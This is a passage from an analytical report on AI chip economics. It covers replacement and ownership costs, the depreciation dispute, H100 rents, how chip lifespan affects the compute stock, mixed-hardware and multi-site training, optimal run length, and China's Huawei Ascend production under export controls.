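Goedecke gives rough figures for the B100, a Blackwell chip, which supposedly draws twice as much power as an A100 but does five times as much work. In a data centre with no spare power, one B100 can replace two A100s and do 2.5 times as much work. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, a later article by Kshirsagar, gives a rental price of $1.35 an hour for the A100 in December 2025, so two A100s bring in $2.70 an hour. If customers paid the same for the same amount of work, a B100 would bring in $6.75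 an hour.

The difference is about $35,000 a year. Suppose the B100 and its share of the server cost $50,000, and owning them costs 44% of that price per year, a figure we derive below. The annual cost is then $22,000, so replacing two working A100s would be worthwhile. If the data centre had spare power, however, the owner would do better to keep the A100s and add the B100. Oak Ridge faced a similar choice with Titan, which could have kept running, but the laboratory preferred to spend its money and staff time on the newer Summit.

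If new chips were identical to old ones, replacing a working chip would never make financial sense, because the owner would pay for the new one and earn no more from it. Owners would retire a chip only when it failed, or when it broke down so often that repairs and lost work cost more than a replacement.

Loss of software support can also end a chip's service. Zeoli notes that Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from its main programming software in August 2025, eight years after the chip's launch. Nvidia would have less reason to do this if its designs had stopped changing. Software updates can also extend a chip's economic life. Alpine Macro says they have made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch.

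### The yearly cost of owning a chip

Suppose that a company borrows money to buy a group of chips and sells them a year later. It pays interest on the loan, and some of the chips have failed. The rest have lost value, because a buyer can now get the same computing power for less by buying new chips. Adding these costs gives

*yearly cost of ownership = price × (interest + wear + yearly price decline)*

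Interest of 10%, wear of 5% and a price decline of 29% add up to 44% of the purchase price. A 29% annual price decline means that performance per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year, which is between the rate for leading clusters and the faster rate in recent chip sales. The exact total is 43%, because the simple sum counts the lost value of failed chips twice.

If the price of compute is flat, the last term is zero and the total falls to 15%. A $25,000 H100 would then cost $3,750 a year to own instead of $11,000. Flat prices are otherwise bad for buyers, and this saving depends heavily on how quickly chips wear out.

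| Chips that wear out each year | Yearly cost if prices fall 29% a year | Yearly cost at flat prices | Cost falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 11% | 3.6 |
| 5% | 44% | 15% | 2.9 |
| 9% | 48% | 19% | 2.5 |
| 33% | 72% | 43% | 1.7 |

The bottom row roughly corresponds to chips lasting three years on average. Owning capacity at flat prices would then cost about as much as it does now under the 5% assumption. The anonymous architect's claim matters because, if it were true, owners would have to keep buying the same chips over and over during a stall. With durable chips, wear makes up a third of the cost of ownership when prices are flat and a ninth when they are falling, so flat prices would give buyers a stronger reason to pay for better cooling and repairs.

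The formula leaves out electricity, buildings, networking, staff and taxes, and assumes the chips don't sit idle. Electricity for an H100 costs around $0.10 an hour, or almost $900 a year. Adding it brings the totals to about 47% and 19% of the chip's price, so the cost falls by a factor of about 2.6 instead of 2.9. Including buildings and staff would reduce the relative saving further, because a stall doesn't make them cheaper.

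Owners and lenders would also have to believe that the stall would last. If they thought there was a 25% chance each year that a new chip would halve the price of compute, they would have to allow for an average loss of 12.5% a year. That would raise the yearly cost of ownership to 27.5%, from 15% with flat prices.

The saving also comes only once. If prices stall, the H100's yearly cost drops to $3,750 and stays there. If prices keep falling 29% a year, the yearly cost of the same computing power falls from $11,000 in the first year to $3,900 in the fourth and $2,800 in the fifth. From the fifth year on, computing power is therefore more expensive if prices have stalled. Longer service lives also increase the number of working chips, but that number eventually levels off if purchases do.

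### The dispute over depreciation

Companies record the falling value of their chips as depreciation. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses if its accounting life is four years. With an eight-year life it adds $5,000 a year, so the company reports a higher profit although nothing else has changed.

Cloud companies began depreciating their servers over longer periods before the AI boom. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) reports that Amazon moved from three years to four in 2020, and that by 2023 Amazon, Google and Microsoft all used six. At the start of 2025, Amazon went back to five years for some of its servers and network equipment because AI technology was changing faster, although SiliconANGLE says the big clouds still use six. Meta lengthened its period to five and a half years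 at about the same time. Among companies that mainly rent out AI chips, CoreWeave uses six years, Lambda five and Nebius four.

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, who predicted the 2008 housing crash, accused the industry of using these long depreciation periods to inflate its profits. Ma reports that Burry called the practice "one of the most common frauds in the modern era" and estimated that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Kshirsagar argues that long periods also help the largest companies compete, because they can report low costs and sell AI services cheaply while they win customers.

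Nvidia replied that old chips have plenty of buyers, who use them for inference and other less demanding work. Princeton CITP accepts that this could justify a lifespan of five or six years in principle, but doubts that the market is large enough. Nvidia sells more than $115 billion of data-centre products a year, and buyers of used H100s also need power, cooling and expertise. Many of the possible buyers are therefore the companies that want to sell. New chips also keep making the old ones less attractive.

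The ownership formula partly supports Burry. If computing power gets 29% cheaper each year and 5% of chips fail, a group of chips loses about a third of its value in the first year, as it would under a three-year depreciation schedule. After three years the group is worth 31% of its original price, compared with 50% under a six-year schedule. Zeoli similarly argues that a GPU earns most of its money early and that the big cloud companies' schedules don't reflect this. The calculation assumes that the value of old chips follows the price of new ones, but old chips can keep more of their value when new ones are scarce.

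If chips stopped improving, the companies that Burry accuses of overstating their profits would instead be understating them. A six-year depreciation schedule would value their chips at zero after six years. But if 5% failed each year, 74% would still be working, and each would do as much as a new chip at the same price.

The dispute has continued through 2026. In September, Zeoli still gave six years as the usual accounting life. Rajgopal reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal thinks both sides need better evidence, because old chips that still work don't prove that the accounts are right or that the investment earned enough, which depends on what customers pay for them.

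### What H100 rents imply

The price of renting an H100 peaked at over $8 an hour and had fallen to $2.10 by 17 December 2025. An owner could still recover the purchase price and make a profit at $2.10, because Patel estimates that an H100 costs $1.40 an hour, including the purchase price spread over five years. Princeton CITP's argument that H100 and A100 rents covered little more than the cost of keeping the chips running therefore seems wrong for the H100.

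Princeton CITP also expected that once Blackwell chips were widely available, H100s would not be worth running at any price in data centres short of power. Blackwell sales grew quickly, but H100 rental prices rose. Patel says that in early 2026 some AI developers signed two- to three-year contracts for H100s that were about two years old, at up to $2.40 an hour. At that price, a three-year contract brings in about $63,000 per chip, slightly more than Patel's estimate of the chip's total cost over five years.

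Patel explains that H100 rents have not fallen as usually predicted because newer chips are scarce. If Nvidia could make unlimited numbers of its newest chips, an H100 that rented for $2 in 2024 would rent for about $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. Because supply is limited, the rent depends on what customers can do with an H100, and better AI models have made this more valuable. Patel says that GPT-5.4, for example, is much better than GPT-4 and cheaper to run, so the same H100 can produce more and better text.

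At these rents, few owners have a reason to retire H100s unless they lack spare power and can get newer chips. Early customers who locked in low rates for five years have benefited, and owners whose contracts ended in 2026 could charge more. But the high rents are evidence of a shortage and may not last. If factories caught up with demand, rents would fall even if chips had stopped improving.

Rents could fall a long way without forcing old chips out of service. If prices stayed flat, owning a $25,000 H100 would cost about $0.43 an hour, plus $0.10 for electricity and the cost of the server, building and staff. Competition would push rents towards that total, since nobody would pay more to rent an old H100 than an identical new one. The owner of an old chip has already paid for it and needs only enough rent to cover the running costs, so the chip would still be worth running.

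## How much would older, accumulated chips add to frontier training?

Keeping AI chips for eight years instead of four would add less than 3% to the world's stock while output is growing 2.5-fold a year. If output stopped growing, the longer lifetime would eventually double the stock. Old chips could help the largest training runs without being used in them, by taking over other work and freeing newer chips. Developers could also give each run a larger share of the stock or let it run for longer, but each of these gains has a limit.

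### How service life affects the stock

Suppose that factories make F units of computing capacity a year, that F grows at a continuous rate g, and that every chip works for exactly L years. (The continuous rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so 2.5-fold growth means g = 0.92.) A years ago, output was lower, at F × e^(−gA). Adding up the output of the past L years gives the installed stock K:

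*K = F × (1 − e^(−gL)) ÷ g*

When output is constant, this simplifies to K = F × L, so if chips last four years, the stock equals four years' output.

If g and L stay the same, F is the only variable on the right-hand side that changes over time, so the stock grows exactly as fast as output. A longer service life makes the stock larger by a fixed percentage but doesn't make it grow faster in the long run.

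When L doubles from four years to eight, that percentage is 1 ÷ (yearly growth factor)^4. The additional chips are those between four and eight years old, which made up the entire four-year stock four years ago, so the gain is the size of that earlier stock relative to today's four-year stock.

| Growth of output per year | Stock if chips last 4 years, in years of current output | Stock if they last 8 years | Gain |
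|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.06 | 1.09 | 2.6% |
| 1.6-fold | 1.80 | 2.08 | 15% |
| 36% | 2.30 | 2.97 | 29% |
| 10% | 3.33 | 5.60 | 68% |
| None | 4.00 | 8.00 | 100% |

The 36% row shows how fast AI chip output might grow once most of the world's EUV tools are making AI chips. Old chips would then matter much more than they do now, but mainly because the supply of new chips would be growing more slowly.

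Sales figures fit the top row fairly well. Epoch AI estimates that the industry sold about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, an annual rate of 16 million. For 2.5-fold growth, the formula gives a stock of 17 million, not far below the 20 million the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

The oldest chips in the same data contribute little. Epoch AI's database lists 2022 sales of about 283,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.4% of the total sold by the end of 2025. It also lists almost 900,000 A100s sold since the start of 2022, but their combined computing power equals that of only about 280,000 H100s. If chips had stopped improving, the old ones would make up a somewhat larger share.

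### What happens after a boom

The stock of AI chips could keep growing for years after chip production stopped growing, because the stock is very young after a boom. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of the year. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, a new flagship Nvidia chip usually makes up most of Nvidia capacity within three years.

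When most chips are new, few are due for retirement. If output has been growing 2.5-fold a year and chips last four years, owners retire only one unit of capacity for every 39 they install. If output then stays constant, retirements rise to 6% of installations after one year, 16% after two, 40% after three and 100% after four, at which point the stock stops growing.

| Years after output freezes | Stock if chips last 4 years (start = 1) | Stock if chips last 8 years (start = 1) |
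|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 3.8 | 7.3 |

Chip service life has little effect on growth in the first two years, but after that it determines whether total growth stops at 3.8-fold or continues to 7.3-fold. Even if chips last eight years, annual growth slows quickly, from over 90% in the first year to 24% in the fourth and 5% in the eighth.

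If prices are flat, constant output means constant spending on chips, but the owners would need more electricity each year. If the hardware drew 20 GW at the start and its efficiency didn't improve, a stock 7.3 times as large would need about 147 GW. That is slightly more than the slow path in the electricity section required by 2030, but developers would have eight years to build the capacity.

The faster chip output was growing before it froze, the more the stock would grow afterwards. With eight-year chip lives, the stock would grow 7.3-fold if output had been growing 2.5-fold a year, 3.9-fold at 1.6-fold a year, and only 1.4-fold at 10% a year.

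In practice, chips fail at different ages. If 5% fail each year and owners retire no others, the stock after eight years is about seven times its original size, almost the same as if every chip lasted exactly eight years. But it continues to grow slowly, and would take several decades to approach its limit of about 19 times the original size.

### When chips stop training frontier models

A chip can work for years after developers have stopped using it for their largest models. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip design's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. A model counted as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was published. For designs since Nvidia's V100, the median was 3.9 years.

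That median comes from just five designs, with lifespans of 2.3 to 4.5 years. Epoch AI started with 149 frontier models and 14 chip designs, then excluded any design used to train a frontier model in the previous seven months, since developers might use it again. It chose seven months because 95% of the gaps between frontier models trained on the same recent design were no longer than that. Seven designs older than the V100 had a median lifespan of 2.6 years, but developers then used a wider variety of chips and trained only about two frontier models on each.

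The median may be too low because Epoch AI left out designs that developers were still using. A survival analysis like those of Titan's GPUs would have included them and might have given a higher figure. Companies often publish a model weeks or months after training it, which causes a smaller error that raises the median. Epoch AI also couldn't identify the hardware behind 24 frontier models, nine of which could have affected the result.

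These lifespans are measured from the design's release, so a chip bought two years after release would have had only about two years at the frontier. Some designs lasted longer in less demanding work. Among all the models Epoch AI considers notable, one design was still in use 6.5 years after its release.

If developers stop using old chips mainly because better ones come out, 3.9 years is a poor guide to how long a chip could train frontier models during a stall. A new H100 would be no faster than one from 2022, so the older one could stay in the largest cluster until it failed. But if designs kept changing while the price per FLOP stayed flat, the accumulated stock would contain many different chips.

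### Training on mixed hardware

Different types of chip are hard to combine in one training run because the chips usually have to wait for each other. In data-parallel training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different examples. After each step, the groups average the changes they have calculated, and none can continue until the slowest has finished.

Suppose a developer adds 100,000 A100s to a cluster of 100,000 H100s. If every chip gets the same amount of work, the H100s have to wait for the A100s, and the cluster runs at the speed of about 67,000 H100s, which is slower than without the A100s. If each A100 gets a third as much work as each H100, the cluster could reach the speed of about 133,000 H100s.

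Dividing the work in proportion to speed is difficult, though, because chips also differ in memory. *MemX* (2026), which describes a system for training on GPUs from different manufacturers, explains that the usual way of dividing a model into stages fails on such clusters because the GPUs' speed and memory don't match. A fast chip with little memory may not have room for the part of the model it could otherwise process. Long documents add another difficulty because, according to *HexiSeq* (2026), most systems for training on them give every GPU an equally long piece of text, even though GPU generations differ in speed, memory size and memory bandwidth.

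Most training software was designed for identical chips, which are much simpler to plan for. *Tangram* (2026) points out that when all the GPUs are the same, it doesn't matter which one gets which part of the model. With several types of GPU, the software has to choose both how to divide the model and where to put each part. Companies have a growing reason to solve this problem because they keep their old GPUs to recover the purchase price, which leaves them with mixed clusters.

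Engineers have made some progress in training models on mixed GPUs. *Zorse* (Guo, 2025) describes a system that can divide a model into unequal stages and put different GPUs in the same data-parallel group. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports a mixed system that reached up to 98% of the throughput of an all-Nvidia one. But the models had only seven or eight billion parameters, and frontier models can have trillions. Mixed hardware is also rare at the frontier, where Epoch AI found only four models trained on more than one chip design.

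Google has tried to avoid the problem by letting groups of chips work at different speeds. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) divide a cluster into "learners", each of which trains its own copy of the model on its own data without waiting for the others. They split the model into 24 fragments, and at each step a central program combines the learners' latest versions of one fragment. The program needs only one learner to proceed, but waits briefly for others if there is time, and it gives more weight to learners that have processed more data.

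Douillard and colleagues tested this on eight learners using two generations of Google's TPUs. They adjusted the number of chips per learner to suit the chips' memory, which left the slowest learner 18% behind the fastest. They then added another 10% variation in speed. When every learner had to wait for all the others, the cluster spent 84% of its time on useful work. With the new method this rose to 100%, and the model did about as well on text and image tests. Without the brief wait, the average score on image tests fell from about 37 to 26.

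In the experiment, old and new chips trained a model together with little loss, but the model was small, with two billion parameters, and the learners ran at fairly similar speeds. With a much older generation of chips, a developer would need several times as many in each old learner to keep pace with the new ones, and the chips in each learner would together have to hold the whole model.

### Training at several sites

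Many old chips are in older data centres, far from the newest ones. The distance matters because more data has to move each second as more chips join a run. According to an Epoch AI text reproduced by Longterm Wiki, this traffic limits how many GPUs can usefully take part in a run of a given length. If chips stopped improving, developers would reach the limit sooner, because adding chips would be the only way to make a run of the same length larger.

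The Decoupled DiLoCo training method reduces the amount of data that sites have to exchange. Douillard (2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*) reports that it required 0.84 gigabits per second in a simulation with eight data centres, compared with 198 for conventional data-parallel training. Google also used the method to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions connected at 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional methods.

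A model with a trillion parameters would have about 83 times as much data to exchange. If each step took as long as before, the connections would need to carry roughly 170 to 420 gigabits per second. That seems affordable for sites that cost tens of billions of dollars, but nobody has shown that this method would produce equally good results at that scale. The largest model in the paper's own comparisons had nine billion parameters, and it matched conventional training.

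Larger runs also have more interruptions. Douillard and colleagues simulated clusters in which each chip caused one interruption a year. Conventional training that could continue without the failed part of the cluster spent 88% of its capacity on useful work with 150,000 chips, but only 58% with 1.2 million. Dividing the training among eight learners raised these figures to 98% and 88%, because a failure stopped only one learner.

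The simulation assumes a pessimistic failure rate, since Meta's Llama 3 run had only about one unexpected interruption a year for every six chips. But failures would still become a more serious problem if chips stopped improving, because a run ten times as large would need about ten times as many chips, and some of them would be old.

### Other work for old chips

Old chips could contribute to frontier training indirectly, by taking over other work and freeing newer chips for training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about equally between serving users and research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs that produce released models made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024.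 The figures for two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%.

If OpenAI's proportion was similar in 2025, final training runs used about 5% of its compute, and the other 95% went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and serving users. Many of these jobs can run on small groups of chips rather than one huge cluster of identical hardware.

A developer can therefore usually benefit from old chips without putting them into a frontier run. If output is constant and chips last eight years, half the stock is less than four years old. Even a run that used 10% of the world's stock would fit easily into the newer half, while the older half served users and ran experiments. So doubling chips' service life could double the compute available for frontier runs, if developers could buy or rent the newer chips that the older ones freed up.

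Inference isn't always the best use for old chips, although analysts often suggest it. Newer chips have improved more at running AI agents than at raw arithmetic, so old chips are further behind on long conversations than they are in FLOP/s. They may be better suited to small experiments that depend mainly on arithmetic. This distinction would no longer matter if new chips were identical to the old ones.

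Companies are already matching chips to different kinds of work. Google Cloud says it made two versions of its eighth-generation TPU because the first stage of training, later training and serving users now have different hardware requirements.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely, could also use dispersed old chips. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can use much of the compute. A group of old chips with enough memory for the model could do this at a separate site. The chips would receive new versions of the model from time to time and send back the attempts, but would not need to exchange data with the main cluster at every step.

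If updates arrive slowly, the old chips produce attempts with an outdated version of the model, which may be less useful for training. Reinforcement learning also uses little of the chips' peak speed. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% utilisation for it, compared with 15–35% for earlier stages of training, so a million H100-equivalents of old chips would do less arithmetic in this role than in an ordinary training run.

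### A larger share of the stock

The illustrative run in the first section used 1% of the world's operating AI compute. How much more a developer could use depends first on how much compute it controls. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, with shares based on a worldwide total of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of world's operating compute |
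|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The five together had about 38%. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), the figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are particularly uncertain. Their parent companies also use chips for other purposes, such as recommending posts and advertisements, and Google rents many to customers. A developer with many old or poorly connected chips might also be unable to use all its computing power in one run.

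If OpenAI had used all its chips for 100 days at 40% utilisation, it could have trained a model with 6 × 10^27 FLOP, about 12 times as much as Grok 4. But it would have had to stop serving users and running experiments during that time. With only the half of its chips used for research and development, it could have trained a model with about six times as much compute as Grok 4, but it would still have had to stop its experiments.

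Developers could probably shift some compute from experiments to final training runs. MiniMax's share for final runs was more than twice OpenAI's. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier may need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders, but Z.ai's low share doesn't fit this explanation. Cutting experiments would be risky for a leader because they help determine whether a very expensive run will succeed.

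If developers can't train well across several sites, the size of the largest site is another limit. In late March 2026, the largest was Amazon's New Carlisle. By Epoch AI's estimates, it had about 690,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.4% of the 20.2 million operating worldwide. In September 2024, the largest was Colossus, with about 100,000, or just under 3% of what the industry had sold by the middle of that year, according to the sales database's incomplete count. The largest site's share of the world's stock therefore changed little, even though the record for a single site grew 3.3-fold a year.

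Colossus 2, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, could perform 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation, more than seven times the compute used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027, so the largest site's share of the world's stock will probably fall until then. By early 2028, two sites should have around 3.5 million H100-equivalents each. These figures are upper limits for a single run, because an owner may not use a whole data centre as one training cluster. Epoch AI says linking several campuses into one cluster is still uncommon and that developers have demonstrated it only below frontier scale.

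Developers can also get a larger share of the world's compute by renting from competitors. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of the original Colossus and part of Colossus 2. Deals like this help one developer train larger models, but they don't add to the total and they leave the owner with less compute for its own models.

### Longer runs

Making a training run longer is easier than making a cluster larger, because the developer can keep using the same chips. But to finish by the same date, a longer run has to start earlier, with worse technology. A developer who starts a two-year run today can't use the chips and methods that will be available next year.

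Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out how to balance these considerations. Suppose that a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline T, and that the computation a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g. If the developer buys chips and starts the run at time S, the total computation is proportional to

*e^(gS) × (T − S)*

Waiting a little longer increases the first factor at the rate g and reduces the second at the rate 1 ÷ (T − S). The total is largest when the two rates are equal, which happens when the run lasts

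*T − S = 1 ÷ g*

Sevilla and colleagues used a rate of 0.281 for hardware progress, so the best run would last about 3.6 years. Slower hardware progress makes waiting less beneficial and the best run longer. If hardware doesn't improve and nothing else changes, the developer should start immediately.

But better software and larger budgets are also reasons to wait. Sevilla and colleagues used rates of 0.541 for software and 1.03 for budgets. The right-hand column below applies their formulas with hardware progress set to zero.

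| What improves while the developer waits | Best length with hardware progress | Best length without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware only | 3.6 years | No limit |
| Hardware and software | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |
| Hardware and budget | 9.1 months | 11.7 months |
| Hardware, software and budget | 6.5 months | 7.6 months |
| All three, with new chips added during the run | 10.2 months | 12.4 months |

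The bottom row, which Epoch AI added in May 2026, is probably the most realistic for companies whose budgets are growing. If a developer can add chips during a run, it has less reason to wait for a larger budget. But it may not be able to change its training method halfway through, so it still has a reason to wait for better software.

More recent data lead to a similar result. Epoch AI now estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, while hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold. At these rates, the best length for a training run is 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2. If hardware stopped improving but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the best length would be 10.9 months, only about a quarter longer, because most of the benefit of waiting comes from better algorithms. If algorithms improved only twofold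 each year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, the best length without hardware progress would rise to 17 months.

The model leaves out the unpredictability of progress, which Sevilla and colleagues think should make developers prefer shorter runs than those given by the formulas. It also treats developers as owning their chips, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs. When prices are falling, a developer that rents does best to wait and then use a very large number of chips for a short time. Flat prices would remove that reason to wait, but improvements in software would still favour starting late if enough chips were available at once.

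Developers have already used much of the possible gain from longer runs. If the training time of frontier language models keeps growing 1.4-fold a year, Epoch AI expects it to reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027. On that trend, the largest runs lasted about seven and a half months at the end of 2026. Extending them to 10.9 months would increase their compute only about 1.5-fold. A developer whose runs still last 100 days could increase their compute a little over threefold.

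## What does China's build-out with restricted chips show?

China is the closest real example of a country expanding AI compute while its chip technology barely improves. Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, will probably make almost twice as many AI chips in 2026 as in 2025, but with only about 1.6 times the total computing power. Even that growth depends on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled.

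Chinese chipmakers cannot buy EUV tools. The United States has restricted exports of the best AI chips since October 2022 and of high-bandwidth memory since December 2024. But China can still import many other chipmaking machines, and according to Epoch AI, its companies can generally rent restricted chips in data centres abroad.

### Printing fine patterns with older machines

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, prints its most advanced chips using light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV. A single exposure with this light cannot print lines much less than 80 nanometres apart. The finest wiring on a 7-nanometre-class chip needs about half that spacing, so engineers build up the pattern in several rounds.

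Chipmakers can print every second line with one mask and the lines in between with another. They can also coat the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then remove the line, leaving two thin walls. This doubles the number of lines, and repeating the process doubles it again. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips with such methods before it used EUV, so SMIC is using known methods.

Every round requires more coating, etching and cleaning, and usually another exposure. An N3 wafer, for example, has about 70 lithography layers, 20 of them EUV. If a fab had to expose each of those 20 layers three times with older machines, the wafer would need roughly 110 exposures instead of 70. Each exposure must also line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometres, and errors ruin dies.

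Defects do the most harm to large dies, which AI chips need. If defects are spread evenly over the wafer, then

*share of dies that work = e^(−defects per mm² × die area)*

In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip. If 70% of these chips worked, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work at the same defect rate. By the same calculation, 18% of the 665 mm² dies in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, would work, compared with 35% of the 400 mm² dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. Both chips contain two dies. Huawei probably chose smaller dies for the Ascend 950 because a wafer would yield about twice as much working silicon.

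The new 950 is slower than the older 910C, equivalent to about 0.5 H100s rather than 0.76. Per square millimetre, it is only about 10% faster, so China is a useful test of whether compute can keep growing without much better chips. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as TSMC's N3, and Epoch AI expects the next one to fit only 20% more. Lee (2026) reports in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* that a teardown of a recent Huawei phone processor also showed a large gap in energy efficiency.

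### Enough processors, too little memory

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Capacity would then grow 33% a year without EUV, close to the 36% we estimated for the rest of the world once AI uses most EUV capacity.

Huawei needs little of SMIC's 2026 capacity to make its Ascend 950s. About 140 dies of 400 mm² fit on a wafer, and if 35% of them work, each wafer yields enough for roughly 25 chips. Making 1.5 million chips would therefore take 60,000 wafers, or one month of SMIC's capacity. If half the chips failed in packaging, it would take two months.

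SMIC has many other customers, though. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) consider SMIC's capacity a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design skill. James (2026) reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity and was raising prices. Smaller designers may therefore be short of wafers, but Huawei is mainly short of memory.

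Huawei postponed both problems by stockpiling. It obtained about 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC through another company, in violation of export controls. Chinese buyers also acquired 13 million stacks of HBM, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung alone shipped 7 million of those stacks in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the memory controls.

Patel and colleagues predicted that once this stock ran out, China's largest memory maker, CXMT, could supply enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends in 2026. They expected Huawei to make fewer than a million chips in total. Epoch AI similarly estimates 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM, but 1.5 million in total. Much of the difference comes from the 950PR, a version of the new chip that probably uses slower memory, similar to that in phones. Its memory bandwidth is half that of the 910C, so Huawei sells it for the first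 stage of inference, when the chip processes the user's text and does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches from memory.

| Ascend chips made in 2026 | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

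The first three columns are Epoch AI's central estimates, and the smuggling figures are very uncertain. Epoch's total of 880,000 H100-equivalents is less than 4% of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia, and at most 6% at the extremes of its ranges. The Hudson Institute reports a much lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s, or about 155,000 to 400,000 H100s.

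Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, with the combined computing power of around 550,000 H100s. Without the foreign HBM in the table, its 2026 output would be about 500,000 H100-equivalents, slightly less than in 2025. But the 2025 chips also relied heavily on foreign parts, so production from Chinese parts has grown a lot from a very low level.

Huawei's output could keep growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM. That is eight times the 120,000 in the table, or almost threefold growth each year. CXMT is expected to devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Huawei also plans to double the speed of its chips with each generation, mostly by putting more silicon into each package. But 1 million H100-equivalents would be about 1% of Nvidia's output in 2028.

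### CloudMatrix and its successors

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system, introduced in 2025, links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* compares it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 of the same period, which links 72 Blackwell GPUs in a single rack.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
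|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit speed, in 10^15 FLOP/s | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| HBM capacity, in terabytes | 49.2 | 13.8 | 3.6 |
| HBM bandwidth, in terabytes a second | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Power, in kilowatts | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |

Huawei's system is faster, but uses 2.3 times as much power for the same amount of arithmetic. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, calculate slightly larger gaps in power use. They argue that the extra power use matters little in China, which since 2011 has added as much generating capacity as the whole American grid has.

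The system also uses a lot of other resources. It has about 4.4 times as much processor silicon, by die area, as Nvidia's rack and 3.6 times as much HBM, although HBM is what Huawei lacks most. Connecting the chips takes 6,912 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back. Nvidia once designed a similar system with 256 H100s but never put it into production, because the optics made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

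Huawei's system for 2026, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is much larger. The version it exhibited in July had 1,024 Ascend 950s in 16 cabinets, shared 256 terabytes of memory between them, and could reach 10^18 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic or twice that in 4-bit (陶, 2026, *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*). We calculate that this is as fast as two or three of Nvidia's current GB300 racks, depending on the precision. Huawei needed about three chips to match one Blackwell GPU in 2025 and now needs five to seven, partly because its own chips have become smaller.

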